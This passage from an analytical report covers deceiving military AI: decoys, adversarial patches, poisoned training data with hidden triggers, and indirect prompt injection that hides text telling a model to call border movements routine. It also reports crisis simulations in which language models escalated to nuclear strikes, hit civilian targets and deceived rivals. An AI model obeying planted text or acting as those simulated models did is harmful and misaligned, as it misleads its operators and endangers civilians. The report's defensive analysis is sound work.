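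The supply of interceptors may limit defenders more than money does. Ryan and Singer describe these missiles as scarce, and Russia often sends drones first and cruise or ballistic missiles afterwards. A battery that has used up its interceptors on plywood decoys can't buy more before the next wave arrives. *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, also describes mixed salvos that push Ukraine into using interceptors too early.

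Defenders can spend less on each target by using cheaper weapons. *Russia shifts to massive waves of drone strikes, overwhelming Ukrainian air defense* (Kulish, 2025) describes soldiers shooting at drones with machine guns mounted on pickup trucks. Russia responded by flying its drones higher, out of range of small arms (*Russian Drone Warfare*, 2025). Ukraine has also built interceptor drones. Cheap interceptors make decoys much less valuable because defenders can afford to shoot at everything.

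Cooper said that the days of $35,000 drones and of using expensive defences against cheap targets were over, because the drones his forces face now have jet engines and advanced sensors. He was defending his own command's record, and American forces had been firing the expensive missiles as recently as March. If he is right about the drones, the missiles are better value when they hit a real one. But an enemy with expensive drones has more reason to surround them with cheap imitations.

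### Wasted shots, crowded screens and ignored alarms

At its simplest, a decoy makes the defender rate a false target as real. This can waste a missile and distort later decisions. If a commander believes there are six launchers in a wood when there are two, he may move troops, choose a different route or report a build-up that isn't happening. The error then spreads through the situation and threat levels of a fusion system, even if someone later removes the false launchers from the map.

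Large numbers of decoys also hide real targets among false ones. Ukraine's Virazh-Planshet system collects and displays information on the air situation. In the February 2025 account, "everything is red" on its screen, with drones arriving from as many as seven directions. Officers still have to decide which track is heading for a power station, with less time for each. Tracking software also has to match more echoes to more tracks, so it has more chances to mix them up. The defence site Defense Express, quoted by Ukrainian News, says the decoys are meant to open a corridor for the armed drones. While a battery deals with false targets on one side, its other side may be undefended.

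Decoys can also lead defenders to ignore alarms. Suppose a crew facing the same 100 drones tries to save missiles by sorting them, and correctly identifies 80 per cent of each type. It ignores 32 decoys, but also 12 armed drones. It fires 56 missiles instead of 100, saving $30.8 million, but sorting loses money overall if the 12 armed drones do more than about $2.6 million of damage each. If one decoy in four carries a small warhead, the crew also lets through eight decoys that can explode.

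The 80 per cent figure is invented, and no good public evidence shows how often Ukrainian crews have let an armed drone pass because they took it for a decoy. Ihnat's warning that Gerberas can carry explosives suggests that the air force worries about this mistake. Russia can keep its unarmed decoys effective by arming only a few, because the defenders then have a reason to shoot at all of them.

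### Deceiving the commander and his software

In *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* (2025), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, US Army officers Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas argue that deception should now target the enemy's AI as well as his commander. They say cheap drones and commercial satellites have made it very hard to hide an army, so a commander should try to control how the enemy interprets what he sees. That includes deceiving the software that now does some of the interpreting.

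They support this with two historical cases. At Cannae in 216 BCE, the Romans could see almost all of Hannibal's army, including the weak troops in its centre, and attacked there as he had hoped. His stronger forces then surrounded them. In 1944 the Allies could not conceal nearly two million troops in southern England, so they used false radio traffic, dummy equipment and double agents to suggest a landing near Calais. The Germans already expected a landing there and kept their reserves back after the Normandy landings.

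Askew and Salinas recommend feeding the enemy's systems data that is accurate but misleading. They also suggest overwhelming the software with false signals, showing it things unlike its training data, attacking the sensors that supply it, and breaking commanders' trust in it.

These methods can work against each other, because the deceiver needs a commander to trust the software that gives him a false picture. Once he stops trusting it, he may send a scout and discover the truth. A deceiver therefore has to choose between making the enemy confidently wrong and making him unsure of everything. Neither historical case can settle how well this would work on a trained model, because the Romans and Germans who were fooled relied on human judgment.

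Combining several kinds of sensor makes decoys more expensive. Ryan and Singer include this idea among ten maxims from a 1981 CIA research project, as "Jones's Lemma", named after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones. It holds that deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information. The heaters, transmitters and tyre tracks added to decoys in Ukraine are good evidence for it. An army that must equip every decoy this way will have fewer decoys.

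But the second half of the lemma is that, within limits, the more channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the victim is to believe him. If every decoy comes with a heater and a transmitter, a match in shape, heat and radio signals no longer shows that a launcher is real. Fusion software that still relies on the match will assign high confidence to a wrong identification, as with forged transponder replies.

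Geist and Blumenthal (2019) similarly argued in *Military Deception* that wrong assumptions in the fusion method lead to wrong conclusions, however good the AI is. They added that fusion on this scale needs mathematical shortcuts that sometimes give wrong answers and that an enemy might learn to exploit.

Fusion also needs several sensors to observe the same object in time. A launcher may stay in a wood for hours, long enough for a drone, a satellite and a radio receiver to observe it in turn. But a battery commander facing a hundred drones at night may have only a radar track for most of them, and radar is the only one of these sensors that a Luneburg lens deceives.

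Fusion also doesn't help when every object is real. In 2024 Ukraine moved a large number of troops to the Sumy region, ostensibly to defend it, and then used them to invade Russia's Kursk region. More sensors would have confirmed the troops' presence but not revealed their purpose. This supports Askew and Salinas's point about data that is accurate but misleading, although there is no sign that Russian AI contributed to Russia's mistake.

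Sensor fusion mostly works against physical decoys. It exposes the cheapest ones and forces the enemy to spend more on the rest. Those decoys are still worth buying if they draw out missiles that cost far more, or if the defender has no second sensor to check them with.

### Classifiers in combat

Very little public evidence shows how well AI classifiers distinguish decoys from real targets in combat. Counts of decoy drones don't separate the software's classifications from the crews', and reports of dummy launchers usually don't show whether a model, an analyst or both misidentified them. A side that discovers a weakness in its classifier also has strong reasons to keep it secret.

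The available trials and exercises test different things. The American training unit tests whether soldiers can find a headquarters by its transmissions. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that Chinese troops practise altering how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that AI misidentifies them, and practise noticing when their own AI is wrong. This shows that China's army takes the problem seriously, but it does not measure how often these methods work. Ryan and Singer write that Ukraine uses AI to analyse images for strategic intelligence, and that its military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, has made clear it still needs improvement.

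Ukraine has plenty of decoy flights to train a model on. If 40 per cent of the drones launched were decoys, there were about 2,050 decoys in December 2025. A model trained on their radar tracks might detect small differences in speed or movement that a tired operator would miss. The tracks are hard to label correctly, though. Wreckage can show whether a drone was a Gerbera and whether it carried a warhead, but many drones disappear from radar and are never found. If the training data labels all of these as decoys, some armed drones that failed to arrive will be mislabelled, and the model will learn to classify similar drones as decoys.

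## Laboratory attacks on image recognition

Unlike a decoy, an adversarial example does not have to look convincing to a person. In one well-known case, researchers 3D-printed a turtle with an unusual pattern designed to mislead an image model, and the model classified the turtle as a rifle. The camera had recorded the turtle correctly, but the model gave the pattern far too much weight.

Nearly all the evidence of this kind comes from researchers attacking models in their own laboratories. It is much less certain that an army could do the same to an enemy's drone.

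### How small changes add up

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, the set of photographs that the DASH simulation also used, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A very simple model could multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and classify the picture as a tank if the total is above zero.

Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, the colour values run from 0 to 1, and a picture of a tank scores 0.40. An attacker who knows the weights changes every colour value by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score.

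change in score = 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.61

The score falls to −0.21, so the model no longer labels the image "tank". Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because most of the changes would cancel out. A model that classifies grainy pictures accurately can therefore still be easy to attack. A person would hardly notice either the attack or the noise.

Real image models have many layers, but the principle is similar. Training software calculates how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker can do the same calculation for each pixel, then adjust the picture to increase the error without changing the weights.

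An enemy normally can't edit the pixels a drone's camera records, so researchers also study adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that cover part of a scene. A patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes if only software will process the images.

### What RAND tested

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines whether such attacks would work in a war. In its scenario, American forces use software to search aerial pictures, radar images and intercepted radio for a valuable enemy vehicle, and people check what the software finds. The enemy wants the software to miss the vehicle. The study leaves out decoys and attackers who break into the computer network and alter the data there.

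The researchers first tested how much an attacker needs to know about a model. They trained a small model on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and attacked it by directly changing the pixels of its input images. An attacker without a copy of the model had to build a substitute, design the attack against the substitute, and hope it would also work on the original.

| What the attacker had | Model's accuracy |
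|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| An exact copy of the model | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

CIFAR-10 contains pictures of ten kinds of object, so random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Even the least informed attacker made the model almost useless. Secrecy gave surprisingly little protection, though Zhang and colleagues caution that CIFAR-10 pictures are very similar, which may have made it easy to build a good stand-in.

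The researchers then tested the patches outdoors, using a drone to film a Jeep Wrangler from heights of up to 400 feet as it drove around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert. They attacked three detection models and assumed that the attacker knew everything about them. When they added the patches to pictures digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. Printed patches on the real Jeep were much less effective. At about 100 feet (30 metres), they made models detect the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly, and the patches stopped working.

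The researchers concluded that hiding something from a distant reconnaissance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field. Such a patch would suit only a target that rarely moves. They also calculated that, at 30 frames a second, a patch that worked in 99 per cent of video frames would still let the software identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which is doubtful, because a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, almost identical one.

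Height is also only a rough guide to how much detail an image contains, since a long lens can capture fine detail from far away. More importantly, the models could still find the Jeep when its patch had become a blur. The patch can work only if the enemy's camera is sharp enough to record its pattern, but the model may need much less detail to find the vehicle.

The exact limit of 100 feet shouldn't be taken too seriously. The trial used one vehicle and one method of designing patches. None of the models had a category for Jeeps, and one of them often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

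The team used simulation to test attacks on radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along an aircraft's or satellite's path into an image. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates at right angles, appears in the image as a bright spot. Adding simulated reflectors to the vehicles reduced a model's mean average precision, a score for finding and correctly labelling objects, from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors placed at random had no effect. After the team retrained the model on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56 per cent. The reflectors also draw attention to the place the enemy wants to hide.

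In a test on voice recordings, simple distortions fooled speaker-identification software more often than a sophisticated adversarial attack did. The software's accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 70 per cent under the attack, to 56 per cent when the researchers added static, and to 32 per cent when they lowered the recording's sampling rate. The comparison is a little unfair, because the attack was originally designed to fool transcription software. The attack also failed when the team played it over a radio.

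Zhang and colleagues judged that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic papers implied. They failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the papers had included only the best examples. Their conclusion is reasonable for a distant aircraft looking for a vehicle, but weaker for a drone flying just above the trees.

### Patches on cars seen from above

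An earlier field trial had produced better results for the attacker. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patches on or around three real cars and filmed them from about 40 and 60 metres up, higher than RAND's limit. The patches lowered the model's confidence that a car was present by between 25 and 80 per cent on average, depending on the car, the light and the patch's position. But the researchers had designed the patches using pictures of the same street and car park, and a model can still detect a car with lower confidence.

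*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports new digital tests, but its table of physical results comes from Du's trial, not a second field test. In the digital tests, a patch on the roof cut a detector's average precision from 56 to 6 per cent, and a random pattern in the same place cut it to 20 per cent. About 70 per cent of the drop therefore came from covering the roof, which an army could do with a tarpaulin, although Woo and Lee credit the designed pattern with most of the drop.

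Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, separated the two effects more carefully by comparing each designed decal with a control of the same size. They also limited the design to what a vehicle's flat panel could hold, a printer could reproduce and an airborne camera could see. Against four models that draw boxes around vehicles, the pattern itself added at most 2.6 percentage points to the attack's success rate. Some models that label every pixel were much more vulnerable. The table gives simulated results for one of these, with the camera looking almost straight down.

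| Camera height | Test views | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 metres | 68 | 69% |
| 30–40 metres | 55 | 18% |
| 40–50 metres | 60 | 7% |
| 50–63 metres | 55 | 4% |

The steep fall begins at about 30 metres, as RAND's did. The cameras and patches differed, so the match is partly luck, but both falls have the same cause. When each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is only 36 pixels wide. If its pattern has 256 points across, about seven of them blend into each pixel and the fine detail disappears.

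A real decal also has to work on more than one picture. In 24 test views, patterns designed separately for each picture succeeded every time, while a single printable pattern used for every vehicle and height succeeded in 42 per cent. Designing a pattern for each picture resembles an attack on a digital file, since someone decorating a lorry can't print a new decal each time the drone moves.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances that matched the simulated heights. None of the 21 attacks within the simulated range succeeded, though one at closer range did. The 21 failures put the true success rate within the simulated range below 13.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This counts against the decal but doesn't prove that it is useless, because if the simulation's prediction of 12.1 per cent were correct,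 there would still be about a 7 per cent chance of 21 failures in a row.

Model cars are common in this research. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale Audis for what it calls real-world tests. Scale models can show whether a pattern still works once printed, but not how it would look through haze or under mud.

### Clothing, heat and radar since 2025

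Camouflage for people can cover more of the target than a roof decal. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed printed clothing in military colours. In digital tests, it hid people from the model it was designed against 93 per cent of the time, and from seven other models 40 to 96 per cent of the time. When they designed the clothing against a different model, the figures dropped to 67 per cent for that model and 14 to 79 per cent for the others. An attacker who guesses wrong about the enemy's software may therefore get much less protection.

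Yan and colleagues also used a drone to film a person wearing the printed clothes. They report that the attack stayed effective, but give the success rates only in a chart. They designed the pattern for views from 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so it is better suited to hiding from a low, distant drone than from one directly overhead.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB, tested patterns that look like ordinary splinter camouflage. The best one cut a detector's average precision for people to 0.26, from 0.70 with an undesigned pattern in the same colours. Changing the colours removed most of the effect, so fading, dirt or evening light might also weaken it, but the researchers have left physical tests for later.

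Infrared cameras may be easier to fool because they detect heat, so a simple cold shape can change the picture. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports a 92.59 per cent success rate in physical trials of cold patches meant to hide pedestrians. The researchers also tested the patches digitally on nine detectors and five sets of images. *AdvDyn* (2026) reduced one infrared detector's average precision from 98 to 38 per cent. In its tests, the size and contrast of the patch mattered most, so a plain cold sheet might have much of the same effect. These results challenge RAND's conclusion more strongly than anything published on roof decals, since RAND did not test infrared. But success against a pedestrian detector does not show that a patch could hide a tank with a hot engine.

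Radar attacks have improved only in simulation. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) used software to select positions for four corner reflectors on and around a vehicle. Unlike earlier methods, it did not assume that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction. The arrangement fooled the image recognition model 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent for randomly arranged reflectors. With eight reflectors, the rate rose to 82.2 per cent.

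The reflectors must be positioned exactly, and a vehicle loses the effect if it moves away from reflectors placed on the ground. Lemeire and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system. After retraining, RAND's model could recognise a vehicle despite a reflector at its centre. It is unclear whether retraining would help as much when the enemy can keep changing the arrangement of reflectors.

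### Poisoned training data

With data poisoning, the attacker acts before the model is in use. The simplest kind adds wrong labels to make the model less accurate overall. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a particular mark appears in the picture. It then gives the answer the attacker wants.

An enemy might be able to plant a hidden trigger in an image recognition model without access to the defender's computers. Suppose a defender trains a model on 10,000 pictures, including 50 of decoy launchers that the enemy has painted with the same small symbol. Analysts correctly label all 50 as decoys. The model may then learn to associate the symbol with decoys, and the enemy could paint it on a real launcher so that the model classifies the launcher as a decoy. Checking the training labels would not reveal the problem, because they are all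 correct.

The 50 pictures make up 0.5 per cent of the training data but include every picture that contains the symbol. Adding 90,000 ordinary pictures would reduce their share to 0.05 per cent without giving the model any examples that contradict the rule. The percentage of poisoned data is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Whether the model learns the rule depends on how visible the symbol is and how many examples there are, so a threshold from one laboratory dataset can't be applied to a military one.

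Armies are exposed to tampering with training data because they need pictures of enemy equipment, and the enemy decides how its equipment looks. The overnight retraining that helped Maven recognise Russian tanks in 2022 would also have given a prepared enemy a quick way to influence the model. Radar images are expensive to collect and often secret, so many researchers rely on the same few public datasets, and a corrupted copy of one could affect many models.

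A test on ordinary pictures won't reveal a hidden trigger, because the model identifies those correctly. Tools that highlight the part of a picture a model relied on might show that it relied on the trigger symbol. The Forge article notes that explanation tools can help people find false correlations but do not make a model harder to fool.

### What the defences cost

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it to answer correctly. *ARMOR* (2026) applies the idea to aerial detectors with little training data. Generating the attacks slows training. The method can also lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, because the model stops using some faint patterns that are useful but easy to manipulate.

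The value of hardening an image-recognition model against attack depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose an ordinary model is right on 90 per cent of normal pictures and 10 per cent of attacked ones, while a hardened model is right on 80 per cent of normal pictures and 60 per cent of attacked ones. The hardened model makes fewer errors overall only if more than one picture in six has been attacked. Even below that share, an army might prefer the hardened model if the attacked pictures are likely to contain the most dangerous targets.

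After retraining, RAND's radar model scored 56 per cent on vehicles with reflectors, close to its earlier 57 per cent on normal images. But the retraining used the same kind of reflector, in the same position, as the test, and a new attack could require another round. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, after finding an attack, developers would need days to weeks to produce a software fix and then hours to install it. Finding the attack might take much longer, because a successful one leaves no detection to check.

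Their other defences had clearer drawbacks. Scrambling the pixels before the model saw them made attacks much less effective but cut accuracy by 20 per cent. Splitting the training data among three models, so that two could be kept in reserve, left each one weaker. Under attack, these models were right only 10 to 12 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all the data.

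A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. One method divides a picture into overlapping vertical strips and has the model vote on each. Suppose a picture is 100 pixel columns wide and the model votes on 100 strips, each ten columns wide, with strips at the right edge wrapping around to the left. A patch 15 columns wide can touch at most 24 strips.

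strips a patch can touch = 15 + 10 − 1 = 24

At worst, the patch moves 24 votes from the leading answer to the runner-up, which changes the gap between them by 48. If "tank" has 80 votes and "lorry" has 15, the gap is 65 and no patch of that size can change the result. If the votes are 70 and 25, the gap is 45, so a changed result can't be ruled out.

Because each vote uses only a tenth of the picture, the model makes more mistakes on normal images. The guarantee covers only patches up to the chosen size. It also applies to wrong answers, so a model that confidently mistakes a bus for a tank would have that error certified. Shrestha and colleagues mention certified defences as one possible answer to their decals but did not test any defence.

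Comparing sensors doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but the defender has to choose what to do when their readings conflict. Suppose that a camera and a radar each detect 90 per cent of real vehicles and give false alarms in 5 per cent of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Vehicles detected | Empty scenes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 99% | 9.75% |
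| Both must agree | 81% | 0.25% |

Accepting a detection from either sensor works better against hidden vehicles, because the enemy has to fool both sensors to hide one. Requiring both sensors to agree works better against decoys. If the enemy uses hidden vehicles and decoys together, the first rule accepts more decoys and the second misses more hidden vehicles.

RAND recommended combining sensors partly because attacks at the time worked on only one kind of sensor, but this is becoming less true. *MEC-Patch* (2026) presents a design for a single patch that attacks visible-light and infrared cameras together. A printed patch should not affect radar, which works differently, but a drone that has only these two kinds of camera may have less protection than its designers expect.

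Sensors can also fail together when no enemy is deceiving them. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Zhang and colleagues, drawing on the official investigation, write that two of the car's three types of sensor failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time. A military system could make the same mistake if a patch made a vehicle's label switch between "lorry" and "building". The system should keep tracking an object even when it is unsure what the object is.

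### From GARD to SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019. It aimed to develop defences against broad classes of attack, instead of one attack at a time, and shared tools for testing them.

Its successor, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), focuses on attacking complete systems. DARPA is setting up a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to find out how vulnerable military AI is in realistic conditions. The agency writes that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the programme, said in a DARPA statement that nobody had a well-developed way to assess the AI systems already in use.

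AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, describes a four-month planning stage followed by nine months with four exercises, which include repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) discusses a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider several sensors at once and may combine physical objects with cyberattacks, which RAND left out. It will also receive different amounts of information about the systems, so the exercises could show whether secrecy protects a real vehicle better than it protected RAND's small model. No results appear to be public yet.

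## Language models judging an enemy's intentions in simulated crises

Analysts have begun to use language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text), including in the Maven Smart System, to help interpret an enemy's intentions. The evidence consists of the enemy's statements, movements and past behaviour, any of which may be staged.

Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises, but in most of these experiments they recorded what a model did, such as threatening or attacking, not how dangerous it rated the enemy. A model might attack an enemy it had correctly rated as harmless, or hold back because it had missed the signs of an attack.

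### Experiments that scored actions

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which one language model controlled all eight invented nations in each run. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose among 27 actions, from peaceful negotiation to nuclear attack, and could send messages to the others. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

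In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons, but GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, used them in about 7 per cent of its actions. These models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

In one case, GPT-3.5, playing a nation called Red, ordered a full nuclear attack on Purple. Its explanation was that Purple had acquired nuclear weapons. It inferred intent from capability, as the KGB had done with its index. The nations could have lied in their messages, but the researchers planted no false evidence and did not score how well a nation judged another's intentions.

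*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 experts played in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Although GPT-3.5, the oldest model, came closest to the experts by this count, it was more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels.

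In the second half of the game, China tried either to escalate or to keep the status quo, and the experts and all three models responded differently to the two. This shows that the models could use an honest description of China's posture, but the game didn't test whether they could detect a false one. Some other results were fragile. The accuracy of a new American weapon affected the choices of both models tested in Lamparth and colleagues' earlier version, which had 107 experts, but affected neither in the later version.

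In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models attacked civilian objects. LLaMA averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Expected civilian casualties per strike rose as the crises went on. Drinkall measured the choice of target and the harm to civilians, but not whether the models judged the enemy correctly.

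The largest of these studies is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by CSIS and the company Scale AI. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, nuclear threats or strikes made up from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. The benchmark has no right answers, so it can't show which model judges a crisis better.

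### Was the sinking an attack?

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) includes a more direct measure of intent. Five simulated advisers discussed a deadly sinking and then rated how likely it was that an adversary had caused it on purpose. They pointed to mechanical failure and other accidental causes, called for more intelligence, and mostly answered "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", though one effectively abstained.

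Caution was reasonable with so little evidence. But an adviser who always answers "unlikely" can't warn anyone of an attack, and this case alone can't show whether the five would have answered differently if the evidence had pointed to a torpedo. An enemy able to make an attack look like an accident would benefit from their caution.

The five advisers' agreement also adds little evidence, because if one model produced them all, they probably share the same errors, like two sensors that the same cloud can fool. Lamparth and colleagues had a similar problem with their simulated teams, whose discussions showed a "farcical harmony". Instructing the models to play pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the results.

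### Comparing a rival's words with its deeds

The best evidence on deception comes from Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. Reflect: assess how well the rival's announcements have matched its actions.
2. Forecast: predict the rival's next action, with high, medium or low confidence.
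3. Decide: announce an intention and choose an action, which can be different.

The actions formed a ladder of 30 rungs. Payne assigned each rung a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war, but gave the models only the descriptions. The models had to predict each other, so Payne could score their estimates of intent separately from their actions.

| Model | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
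|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its rivals would be, while Gemini tended to overestimate it. This comparison is rough because the models faced different rivals and Gemini played more of the games with deadlines.

The scores also make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. All the conventional options lie between 3 and 100 points, so a forecast of limited sanctions (20) counts as within 50 points if the rival launches a ground advance (70), which an officer on the border would consider a serious error. The last column is more useful for warning, because it counts the times a rival did something far worse than the model forecast. This happened in about 30 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts.

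The models often deceived each other. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones went further than it had announced. Payne writes that its opponents failed to adapt, although they had records of the pattern. This is a little harsh, because the percentages are grouped by the action Claude took, which a rival learned only afterwards. Across all its turns, Claude went well beyond its announcement only about 18 per cent of the time, so a rival that expected a betrayal every turn would usually have been wrong.

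The models also had help comparing a rival's words with its actions. A panel listed the rival's last five announcements and actions and labelled each pair as a match or an escalation beyond the announcement. Real analysts have to work out for themselves what an enemy promised and what it did. According to the most detailed account of the rules, players saw each announcement only on the following turn, together with the corresponding action. If so, they had to interpret a record of kept and broken promises but never had to decide whether to believe a new one.

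### When the record misleads

The worst forecasts came in games with a deadline. In one, GPT-5.2 had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns. On the eighteenth, it threatened to use nuclear weapons but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini concluded that the threats were empty and predicted an all-out conventional effort, writing, "We double down and call that bluff." GPT-5.2 instead chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, so the forecast was badly wrong even before the game's random accident rule turned those strikes into full nuclear war.

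Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had built up its reputation for restraint on purpose. Gemini relied on an accurate record of that restraint, but it wrongly assumed that a rival about to lose everything would behave as it had when there was still time to recover. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

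The accident rule also gave players misleading evidence. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three rungs more severe, and only the player who took the action knew the increase was accidental. The rival saw an escalation that neither player had chosen, much as a commander might after an unauthorised launch.

One scenario came close to testing how models respond to false intelligence. In its briefing, intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the rival was in the final stages of preparing a nuclear strike. Both players appear to have received this warning before either had moved. Claude pointed out that another part of its briefing rated confidence in the intelligence as only moderate, with significant gaps. It began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions and eventually won. In a different game, Gemini launched a full nuclear war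 on turn 4, but by then GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row. These are single games, and Payne did not design them to test whether a model could recognise a false report.

### Answers that change with the wording

Jensen and colleagues cite research by Shrivastava and others showing that rewording a crisis prompt can change a model's decision. Running the same prompt again can also change it. In Jensen and colleagues' own benchmark, all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

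Country names can strongly affect whether a model chooses to strike. The blog post *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes a choice between losing 1,000 civilians and destroying an enemy missile battery, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none of 32 when they were American. In another scenario, Claude playing the United States struck China 10 times out of 12. When Fitoussi swapped only the country names, Claude playing China never struck the United States.

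The nationality effect did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5 and was weaker in Haiku 5.5. These are the newest models in the experiments described here, and there seems to be no public crisis study of the strongest models of late 2026. Fitoussi measured only the decision to strike, because the scenario stated as fact that the enemy was about to fire.

A model can reasonably give different answers for different countries, because countries have different records and doctrines that a good analyst would take into account. Seven of the eight models in the nuclear benchmark chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may be strategically appropriate. A threat estimate is much harder to defend if it changes because one officer wrote that a brigade had "moved forward" and another that it had "pushed forward". An enemy can also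 exploit this sensitivity to wording, because it writes its own announcements and any radio messages it expects others to intercept.

### Text planted in the sources

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it analyses as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a document that looks like an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Unlike data poisoning, it requires no access to the training data, because the attack happens when the model processes the document.

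A headquarters might have a model summarise 200 reports each morning, some of them from public websites. An enemy could add a line to one of those web pages, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system to describe the movements near the border as a routine exercise. An analyst looking at the page would not see the line, but the model would receive it with the rest of the text. If the model followed the instruction, the summary would look normal. The enemy would have written the lie, but the headquarters would also be at fault because it let an untrusted page influence the summary without a check.

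Planted text can also be an ordinary false report with no hidden instruction. Five copies of one report are no better evidence than the original, but an enemy can use a language model to rewrite a false story in many styles. This makes the common origin harder to spot than it was in the newspaper stories that KGB officers forwarded to Moscow.

Rivera and colleagues mention in passing that attacks on a model do not have to come through the user's prompt, but did not test one. Lamparth's and Payne's teams also wrote the briefings themselves and did not report planting any hostile instructions. These crisis games therefore do not measure how often planted text would change a threat estimate.

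Developers can mark which text comes from outside and train the model not to follow instructions in it. Staff can also remove documents one at a time and see whether the assessment changes. With 200 documents, this would take 200 extra runs and could still miss a false story that appeared in several of them. Recording where each report came from would help with copied stories, as long as the record shows the original source and not only the website that repeated it.

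### Confidence and accuracy

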